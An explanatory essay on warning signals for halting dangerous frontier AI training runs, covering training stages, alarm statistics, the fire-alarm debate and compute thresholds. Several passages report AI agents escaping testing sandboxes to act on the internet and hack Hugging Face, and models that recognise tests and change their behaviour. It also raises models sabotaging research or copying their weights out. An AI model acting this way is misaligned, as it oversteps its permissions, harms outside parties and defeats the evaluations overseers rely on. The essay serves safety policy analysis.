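# Warning Signals for Unsafe Frontier AI Training Runs

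## The decision to start a training run and what a warning signal must do

A training run fits an AI model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, on large clusters of specialised chips. Frontier runs are those near or beyond the largest to date, and only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, can afford them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that much of the danger advanced AI poses to the public may result from a few decisions inside these companies. The main ones are whether to start a large run and whether to release the resulting model.

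A warning signal is an observation that raises the probability that a training run is dangerous enough to justify stopping, and that arrives in time to act on. Candidates include the number of arithmetic operations a run will use, scores on tests of dangerous skills, and incidents in which a model misbehaves. A developer or government can set a threshold for any of these, meaning a value or condition, chosen in advance, at which a specified action is due.

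Three dangers dominate the debate, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists them all in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). A model could help people with little scientific training make a chemical or biological weapon, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 puts the model at this level for known weapons. A model could carry out cyberattacks by finding and exploiting flaws unknown to the software's makers. People could also lose control of a model that pursues goals nobody gave it.

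The size of these dangers depends partly on precautions. Whether a model can be misused or slips out of control depends on its safeguards, how carefully its developer trains it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong, as Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A given ability may be tolerable only with strong safeguards.

### The stages of a run

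Developers rarely publish detailed accounts of their training runs. One full account is *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documented six openly released models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. Commercial runs differ in scale and in many other ways but go through broadly the same stages.

Pretraining uses most of the computation, so the K2 Team first settled its main choices in small trial runs. It fitted a rule for the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) across models of several sizes, and it chose its mix of training text by predicting how a full-size model would score on benchmarks. Stopping at this stage wastes the least money, since the large model does not exist yet and most of the budget is unspent. The developer also knows least at this stage, because everything it believes about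 the large model is extrapolation. Anthropic held back at this stage in late 2026, putting off pretraining its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. The largest K2 model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. The team saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and released 68 from the largest model, covering every stage. Checkpoints matter for safety because a developer can pause training at one, test the saved copy and resume later with little lost work.

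A further round of similar training, usually called mid-training, follows on more carefully selected data. The largest K2 model was mid-trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens, during which the length of text it could handle at once rose in steps to 512,000 tokens. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) reports that frontier models now generally include such a stage. The researchers also found that quick measurements on the base model did not correlate reliably with results after the later stages, which makes it harder to judge a model's danger partway through training. To compare recipes, they first had to put each model through a short, fixed round of further training.

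The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this stage teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, among other things. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its largest model, for areas such as search, tool use and scientific reasoning. Each version acted in an environment such as a search engine or a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) while a verifier scored the outcome. The team then merged the five into one model, which took a few minutes, and finished with a round of training on worked demonstrations. The reinforcement learning took 4.7 days of running time, and the training on demonstrations took 8.6 days. A commercial developer may spend far longer, but these figures from one project show how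 quickly a model can change at this stage. A developer can stop before this stage begins or between its parts, and OpenAI did both in August 2026.

Testing continues throughout training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, describes automated tests on several snapshots from training. Other tests took longer, including uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot. It relied on the automated scores to show that this snapshot was comparable to the later one.

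Developers usually use a model internally well before they announce it. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's behaviour, its first such review, before opening an early version to wide internal use on February 24, 2026. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that the company then used the model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The gap was similar for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recorded its observations on September 23, and they were published with the model's release on November 9.

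Release is the last point at which a developer can hold back a model, and the developer can limit release to some users. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for defensive security work but did not make it generally available.

### Why training is a different decision from release

Testing before sale, such as crash-testing cars, is enough for most products because the main danger is to the buyer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that it is not enough for powerful AI, because merely possessing such a model, or using it in-house, can endanger people who never bought it.

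Theft is the simplest case. A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model, even if it was never publicly released. METR pointed out that training is also harder to reverse than the later steps. A company can end the risk from public or internal use by withdrawing the model from its public service or telling staff to stop using it, but halting further training doesn't remove the weights already on disk. Deleting them would help if nobody had copied them yet, but a developer that has just paid for the model has a strong reason to keep them.

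When a model is used internally, an employee could misuse it before safeguards for public use are in place, or the model itself could sabotage research or copy its weights to outside machines. METR noted that harm by the model itself could start during training. In reinforcement learning, the model takes actions with tools as well as predicting text, and a gap in the sandbox can give it access to the real internet.

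In January 2025 this was mostly an argument about the future. By September 2026 Anthropic had followed OpenAI in pausing some reinforcement learning after agents in testing environments took unauthorised action on the internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic also renamed the section it used to call "Release decision process", partly because its risk assessment now also informs whether to continue training.

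Tests before release are still useful, and METR called them probably necessary. The decision whether to start training could prevent more harm than the decision whether to release, but the developer has to make it on worse evidence because there is no model to examine yet.

### Four demands on a warning signal

First, the signal has to come early enough for the developer to respond, and how early that is depends on the response. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that protections against weapons and cyber risks may take a lot of money and time to build, and gives this as one reason to set thresholds before development starts. If securing the weights takes months, a test result from the last week of training is too late to protect them.

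Second, the signal has to track danger, which is harder to do early, as Koessler and colleagues' comparison of three kinds of threshold shows. A developer can forecast how much computation a run will use before it begins, but computation is a very imperfect proxy for risk. The model's capabilities are a better proxy, though measuring them requires a model to test. An estimate of the risk itself, as a probability and severity of harm, would be the ideal basis for a decision, but Koessler and colleagues judged that such estimates were still too unreliable to decide by.

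Third, people outside the company must be able to check the signal. A developer that has invested a great deal of money in a run has a motive to interpret ambiguous results favourably, and a rival is unlikely to slow down on the developer's word alone. Checking is hard even with good access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors saw internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which is better than trusting Anthropic's alone but doesn't let them check the evidence themselves. The evidence is also becoming less objective. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had reached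 the ceiling of many objectively scored tests, so it relied on performance trends and its own staff's impressions. Outsiders cannot check those impressions by rerunning them, as they could with a scored test.

Fourth, the signal must be tied to an action. The Frontier Model Forum warns that decisions become more ad hoc without thresholds set in advance. Most developers' safety frameworks set these thresholds at specified capabilities. Koessler and colleagues add that agreeing on a risk limit in advance leaves less room for motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. A well-known argument that there will never be a shared alarm for advanced AI rests largely on the gap between noticing a sign and agreeing that it is time to act.

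A rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows one way to close that gap. When automated monitoring finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, so the default under uncertainty is to stop. The rule covers only particular activities already under way. Pausing one of these is a much smaller decision than whether to start a very expensive training run, which makes the rule easier to follow.

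### False alarms, misses and lead time

A warning signal can raise a false alarm, which needlessly delays a safe run, or it can miss a dangerous one. Moving the threshold usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other. For example, because Fable 5.1's cyber skills had grown, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the filters that block risky requests to the model, and accepted that they would also block some harmless work. Developers will be less willing to accept false alarms for training runs, because wrongly stopping a run does much more harm than annoying a user by blocking a harmless request.

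Misses can come from weak testing or from the model itself. Some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for that report.

Lead time is the interval between a warning signal and the last moment when acting on it can still prevent the harm. It varies by danger. A bad result just before release leaves time to prevent misuse by the public, but the lead time for theft ended when the weights were created.

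A worked example shows how these quantities fit together. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that 2% of frontier runs are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous runs and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 runs, 20 are dangerous and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 safe runs. That makes 116 flagged runs, of which 18 are dangerous:

18 / (18 + 98) ≈ 15.5%

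So about five in six alarms from a test that sounds accurate are false, because safe runs are much more common than unsafe ones.

The flag can still justify stopping. Let C be the loss from a delay, which the developer bears whether or not the alarm is true, and let H be the harm that stopping avoids if the run really is dangerous. Stopping is worthwhile when 0.155 × H is greater than C, or when H is more than about 6.4 times C. C is not small. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if H is the harm from an epidemic, it would easily exceed 6.4 times C.

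Of the 884 runs that pass the test, 2 are dangerous, or about 0.23%. At that probability, stopping is still the better choice if the harm is more than 442 times the cost of delay. The test therefore changes the decision only when the ratio of harm to cost is between about 6.4 and 442. Someone who puts the ratio below that range would train despite a flag, and someone who puts it above would refuse to train even after a pass, so people who agree about the test can still disagree about the run.

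Stopping a run is harder to justify when the signal comes late. If half the harm can no longer be prevented by then, the total harm at stake must be about 13 times the loss from delay before stopping is worthwhile.

Nobody knows the real values. Aviation regulators can set a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail. Frontier training has no comparable record, and each new model may fail in ways the last one could not. The result depends heavily on the assumed 2% base rate. If the base rate were 0.2%, a run flagged by the same test would have only a 1.8% chance of being dangerous, and the harm would have to be more than 56 times the cost of delay to justify delaying it. At the original 2% base rate, cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% of safe runs raises the chance that a flagged run is dangerous to about 65%.

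## The argument that no shared alarm will sound

One well-known argument implies that people will go on disagreeing about whether AI has become dangerous until it is too late to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky made it in a 2017 essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He was answering researchers who thought AGI was too distant for useful safety work and proposed to start once it looked close. Few people were then talking about stopping training runs, but the reasoning is relevant to any plan that relies on everyone recognising danger at the same moment.

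### Yudkowsky's premises

The argument starts with ordinary fire alarms. Most alarms are false, so a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet people leave when they hear an alarm and hesitate when they see smoke. Yudkowsky argues that the alarm creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone else knows, and so on. Anyone can then leave without looking foolish. Someone who notices smoke has to judge it personally and may be wrong in front of others.

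The next premise is that experts often cannot tell how close a breakthrough is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. These are hand-picked cases, and Yudkowsky grants that people also said "decades" when it really was decades. He argues that not knowing how to do something feels much the same whether success is years or decades away. Outsiders have even less to go on, because the date of a breakthrough depends on what the leading project knows.

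Forecasts about AI looked no more reliable. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive feat they were confident nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. In a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, one group gave even odds that machines could take over every occupation within 121 years. Another group, asked about every task instead, gave even odds within 44 years. The questionnaire may explain part of the gap, because it asked the first group about several specific jobs before asking about all of them.

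A forecaster can reason well and still predict a long wait just before a breakthrough. Suppose a breakthrough has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, with no advance signs. The expected wait is then 20 years, and it is still 20 years the day before the breakthrough arrives. Someone who plans to act when the forecast drops to five years will never act. Real research gives more clues than this, and much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and the critics is about how many more.

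Yudkowsky also argues that sceptics can always reasonably explain a clue away. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, one could conclude that AI had advanced or that chess was easier than it had looked, and Yudkowsky thinks the win mostly showed the latter. The first impressive tasks that AI masters will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so no achievement short of AGI will settle the question for everyone.

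People who need an alarm before they feel free to act will wait too long if none is coming. Yudkowsky offers a test for anyone who claims to be waiting only for better evidence. The person imagines believing that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, in a world where everyone else believes the same and agrees on the right response. If acting now would feel much easier in that world, the person was hesitating because of other people, since the probability hasn't changed.

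The test works less well for a company than for a researcher choosing what to study, because other people's agreement can change what an action achieves. A developer that stops alone may just give a rival the lead, so it could have good reason to hesitate even if nobody there minded looking foolish.

### The smoke-filled room

The main evidence for the psychological claim is an experiment in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latane and Darley, 1968). Experimenters piped artificial smoke through a vent into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. Of those who sat with two actors told to ignore it, only 10% did. The rest sat in eight groups of three with no actors, and in five of those groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

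Some arithmetic shows how large the effect was. If three people each have a 75% chance of reporting and act independently, the chance that at least one of them reports is:

1 − (1 − 0.75)³ ≈ 98%

In fact, three of the eight groups did, or about 38%. We would expect that rate if each member had only about a 14.5% chance of doing so. Eight groups is a small sample, so the exact figure means little, but chance alone can hardly explain a fall from 98% to 38%.

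Later research confirmed that people are less likely to act when others are present. *Bystander Effect*, by Barleben and O'Mahony, summarises a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida, which found that people helped more often alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people helped when alone and under 53% in groups. *The Bystander-Effect*, by Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found a modest average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous, and when the other bystanders were genuine rather than actors playing passive ones. The most striking figure from the smoke-filled room experiment, 10%, came from the condition with actors.

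Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, reworked the 1981 data to examine whether anybody helps, as distinct from whether a given individual does. Where bystanders knew of each other but could not see each other's reactions, a victim was slightly more likely to get help from a group (89%) than from one person (82%). The group figure is an estimate, because each "group" in those studies had only one real participant. Where real groups could watch each other, as in the smoke-filled room, somebody helped in 51% of pairs and 58% of groups of five, while 61% of people who were alone helped. Stalder found no correlation between group size and the chance of help in these studies.

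Evidence from real street conflicts is even more encouraging. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I Be Helped?*, examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander stepped in to calm the conflict in 90.9% of cases, and each additional bystander raised the odds of this by about 10%. Still, most bystanders did not intervene: on average, about 16 were present and fewer than four stepped in.

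A danger from AI, however, is much harder to recognise than a fight. In *Helping as a Function of Number of Bystanders and Ambiguity of Emergency*, Solomon, Solomon and Stone (1978) found across one field study and three laboratory studies that the presence of more bystanders reduced helping more when the emergency was ambiguous. One helper is often enough in a street fight, and one person can report smoke for the whole building, but one cautious AI developer cannot make the others safe. The comforting results about groups therefore apply poorly to training runs. The finding about individuals applies better, because AI companies watch each other closely and the evidence is ambiguous.

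It is less clear why people sat still. Yudkowsky's account is that they didn't want to look frightened. But Katja Grace (2021) points out in *Beyond fire alarms*, a long reply to Yudkowsky, that the students who failed to report the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire. They took it for steam, vapour from the air conditioning, or even a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Latané and Darley leaned towards the view that people see others looking calm and conclude that there is no danger. The explanation matters because an alarm might give embarrassed people permission to act, but people who have misread the danger need better evidence, or need to stop treating a rival's calm as evidence.

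### Grace's reply

Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts and led the survey of 352 researchers, accepts that fear of judgement makes people less cautious. She questions whether they need an alarm to overcome it, starting with whether fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant surrounded by impassive actors stayed put even though a fire alarm was sounding. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then moved readily once someone in a vest told them to go. These videos are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that an alarm doesn't reliably free a group to act.

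Grace suspects that fire alarms, when they do work, work for several ordinary reasons. They wake people who are asleep, and they give a cautious person something more objective to point to than a private worry. In schools and dormitories they also have authority, because staff will insist that everyone leaves, so leaving doesn't reveal who is afraid. The people who wrote the evacuation rule didn't risk embarrassment either, because they wrote it long before any fire and away from it.

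On this view, an alarm is something people build. For fire alarms, people chose how much smoke should set off the siren and taught children what to do when they hear it. An AI developer that sets a threshold in advance and requires its staff to act on it doesn't need what Yudkowsky was looking for, a development in AI so clear that it would persuade everyone by itself. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a small alarm of this type. Requiring staff to act on an alarm doesn't make it accurate, however.

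Grace also describes how groups usually respond to danger when there is no alarm. One person casually asks whether anyone else can smell something. Another agrees, a third goes to look, and concern rises or fades as people compare impressions. Anyone who reacts early makes it less embarrassing for the next person to react. Partial evidence helps at every step, so no single event has to convince everybody.

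History offers some support. Concern about the ozone layer began with a few scientists, and in 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that industrial chemicals were depleting it. National bans on the chemicals followed. Concern about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, also began with a few researchers. It led to the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on safety rules, although some scientists objected until the end. This is the closest of Grace's cases to a halted training run, because the people who accepted limits were doing the experiments themselves.

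The other cases are less encouraging. Climate change and Covid produced much concern, but it rose and fell, people judged each other for too much caution and for too little, and climate change became a marker of political allegiance. Grace concedes that the process is not obviously up to the challenge of AI. The examples are also just those that came to mind, so they show that people can act without an alarm, but not how often they do so in time. Acting in time is the hard part for a training run, because a reinforcement learning stage can change a model within days, whereas concern about the ozone layer could build over years.

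### Signs of nearness, signs of danger, and shocks

Much of the argument over alarms confuses three things that call for different responses. One is a sign that very powerful AI will arrive soon. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, was a candidate. Such a sign is a reason to prepare by funding safety research, writing laws and securing buildings, but it doesn't show whether any particular training run is safe.

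A sign that a training run is dangerous concerns one model and its safeguards. If a test showed that a half-trained model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, that would be a reason to stop or secure the run even if AGI were decades away. AGI could also be close while most training runs remained harmless.

A shock is an event that changes minds by causing harm. It usually persuades more people than a test result does, but it comes too late for its first victims. Even a shock may leave people unsure what to do. Grace suggests that the bombing of Hiroshima was perhaps the closest thing to a moment when the whole world could take nuclear weapons seriously together. Yet Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

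Yudkowsky's argument is about signs that AGI is near, and only part of it applies to the danger of a single training run. People can dispute test results much as they dispute milestones, and forecasting what an unbuilt model will do is hard for the same reasons. But he asks for common knowledge across a whole society, and responding to a dangerous run requires far less. The few companies that train frontier models could agree beforehand on a measurement and a response without first agreeing on when AGI will come, and Grace notes that common knowledge among as few as five people helps.

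### What happened when the milestones passed

People had named several achievements as signs that AGI was near, including winning at Go, which AlphaGo did in 2016. Yudkowsky thought the program's methods showed that existing techniques would generalise further than expected, but anyone could answer that Go had turned out to be another narrow problem, like chess. Another proposed sign was solving Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. One researcher on Yudkowsky's panel was confident that programs then scoring 50 to 60% would not reach 80 or 90% within two years. Language models have long since passed that range, but there is no general agreement about what it meant.

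Yudkowsky also predicted what sceptics would say shortly before AGI arrived: that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a truly sensible conversation. ChatGPT weakened much of the second objection in 2022. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an online explainer, calls its release a partial alarm because public awareness rose and attention to AI safety increased significantly afterwards. The explainer also concludes that AI has now met the proposed benchmarks without most people taking this as a sign that AGI was imminent, as Yudkowsky had predicted.

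Deliberately raising an alarm proved awkward even among people who were already worried. A 2022 forum post, *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*, urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk, to declare that AGI was close. The author withdrew it that April, called it "rash and ill-conceived" and apologised to everyone on the site. The author also gave a practical reason, which was that an alarm was unlikely to produce the careful, concerted effort the problem needed. The author did not withdraw the estimates of when AGI might arrive.

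The calls to slow down in 2026 are harder to interpret. Amodei called for pacing the frontier, and Anthropic and OpenAI both held back some training. They did so without any agreed sign that AGI was close. Grace expected people to behave this way, and it counts against the claim that they will wait for such a sign. However, incidents involving the companies' own models prompted some of the pauses. Those pauses show that developers will respond to a small shock, but they are weaker evidence that a developer would stop because of a forecast or a test score alone.

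The calls also came late for anyone who had hoped for early warning, since Anthropic had by then already put one of its models at the danger level for known weapons. Yudkowsky had allowed in 2017 that the signs might become blatant shortly before the end, with talk of AGI within ten or fifteen years becoming respectable while people continued to disagree. If AGI is a year or two away, 2026 fits that description well. If it is still decades off, developers began to hold back long before they had to, and Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about what people will do without an alarm.

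## Limits on training compute

Lawmakers have already chosen to measure large training runs by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers state it in floating-point operations (FLOP) and write the totals as powers of ten, so 10²⁶ FLOP is ten times as much compute as 10²⁵.

### How to count compute

For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

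training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Suppose a dense model has 400 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the amount that Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, gives for leading models of the time:

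6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Only the parameters a token uses count toward training compute. If those are one-eighth of the 400 billion, the total drops to 4.5 × 10²⁴.

Someone who doesn't know the model's size can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a real run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 25,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 116 days. The same chip works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, so two runs with the same FLOP count may not have done equally useful work.

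### What the legal lines do

The European Union's AI Act sets the lowest legal threshold, at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk". Caputo explains that the developer must evaluate and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. According to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*, the developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or reasonably foreseeing that it will. The rules became enforceable in August 2026.

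California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish safety information when they release a new one and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, which, according to the law firm Davis Polk, explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act has the same compute threshold and similar duties but, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, does not take effect until January 1, 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

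A developer that crosses any of the three compute thresholds takes on extra duties but can continue training. Crossing a threshold also doesn't show that a model is dangerous. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used enough training compute to fall under the European rules, but it was much weaker than the models people use every day in 2026.

Legislators set the thresholds to cover only the few most advanced developers, and the duties on those developers still leave gaps. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's law did not cover the hack. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the incident, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53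 after the hack*.

### Proposals to forbid runs above a line

Some researchers want to ban training runs above a set amount of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Some models that anyone can already download exceed that limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

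Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. They chose a low limit, 10²⁴, because setting it too high could be disastrous. That uncertainty leaves room for very different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight other proposals, four of which name a threshold for a ban. Those thresholds run from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a thousandfold range. An earlier review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), lists treaty proposals with thresholds as low as 10²¹.

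A compute threshold for banning models has to be more accurate than one for scrutinizing them. If a harmless model exceeds the European threshold, its developer has to do some unnecessary tests and reporting, whereas a treaty's threshold would prevent anyone from building it.

### Why compute is attractive as a signal

A rule based on compute can apply before a run starts, because the developer has to reserve chips and a budget in advance. Compute is also less open to interpretation than the results of a test for dangerous abilities, since the developer can calculate it from its own plans.

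Compute also has some connection to danger. Researchers have found that a model's errors in predicting text fall at a fairly steady rate as training uses more compute and data, and Caputo notes that these errors track practical ability reasonably well. The research group Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for capabilities. The proxy works best for models built in the same way at about the same time.

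Large runs are also hard to hide. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and their supply chain is concentrated, so governments could track new chips from the factory. Scher and colleagues propose banning clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored buildings. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A small secret cluster would therefore be of little use for a banned run, at least with the training methods of 2025.

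### Why a fixed line loses its meaning

Training methods improve, so a given ability takes less compute every year. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition model from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years.

More recent estimates for general-purpose models are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 benchmark scores from 179 models to put every model on one scale of ability. They then modelled the relationship between ability and compute:

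ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute when the training recipe stays the same. The researchers estimated it at 0.168 from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each of which came in several sizes. The term b is the quality of the recipe, and among frontier models it rose by about 0.297 a year. For a fixed level of ability, the compute required therefore falls each year by a factor of:

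e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train now would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. In about 15 months, a model trained with less compute than the European threshold could match one that only just counts as a frontier model in California today.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The full range was wide, from no improvement to 50-fold a year, mostly because the three LLaMA families gave different values of k. The table shows how much the choice of rate matters. Its lowest rate is an older estimate that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) relies on, and its highest is what Ho and colleagues got from LLaMA 3.1 alone.

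| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10²⁶ FLOP becomes, after one year | After two years | Time to fall to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 20-fold | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 9 months |

Even a strict ban on larger runs would probably slow progress without stopping it. Frontier models improved by about 0.55 units a year on Ho and colleagues' scale. Their central estimate is that better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year if compute stayed fixed. On those figures, a cap would remove a little under half of the yearly gain. The effect could be larger, since researchers who cannot run big experiments may find fewer improvements.

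Small developers may also benefit less than the sixfold figure suggests. Ho and colleagues assumed that efficiency improves at the same rate at every scale, but some methods help large runs much more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) is consistent with this. Patel and Han trained small models, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, with public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold over six years, or only 1.9-fold a year. The comparison is rough because they used easy benchmarks and left out whatever companies keep secret.

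### Frontier models below the line

In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. His disclosure is the clearest evidence so far that the American threshold is out of date, because California's definition of a frontier model excludes any model below 10²⁶ FLOP, however capable it is.

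Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that people often overestimate the compute needed to train the company's models, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). This weakens one of the main arguments for basing limits on compute, which is that outsiders can check it. They can see chips and data centres, but without inspectors or records they have to guess how a company divides its chips between training, experiments and serving customers.

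The disclosure started an argument about treaties on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the user backslashN wrote that Anthropic had clarified that its figure included reinforcement learning, and called the news really bad for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. The disclosure covered only "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶. Nesov supposed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ and that newer methods had since made training about three times as efficient, in which case an equally capable model would still need about 10²⁶. These numbers are guesses, but Nesov is right that a compute threshold can catch the first model with a dangerous ability and still miss later models that reach it with less compute.

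Total compute still matters. Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments and making training data use so much of it. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A limit on single runs leaves most of that spending untouched, so some people would limit a company's research compute instead.

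### Ability that the count misses

Reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability for the compute it uses. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that learned to reason through problems this way, scored 2.16 on Ho and colleagues' scale. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it came out, scored 2.09, so ranking the two by training compute would have put them in the wrong order.

California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a developer cannot avoid the law by moving work to the later stages. But the total doesn't show how the developer used the compute, and two models with equal totals can differ greatly in ability. Scher and colleagues address this with a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of an existing model. Without it, someone could download a strong model and improve it substantially with a run too small to attract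 attention.

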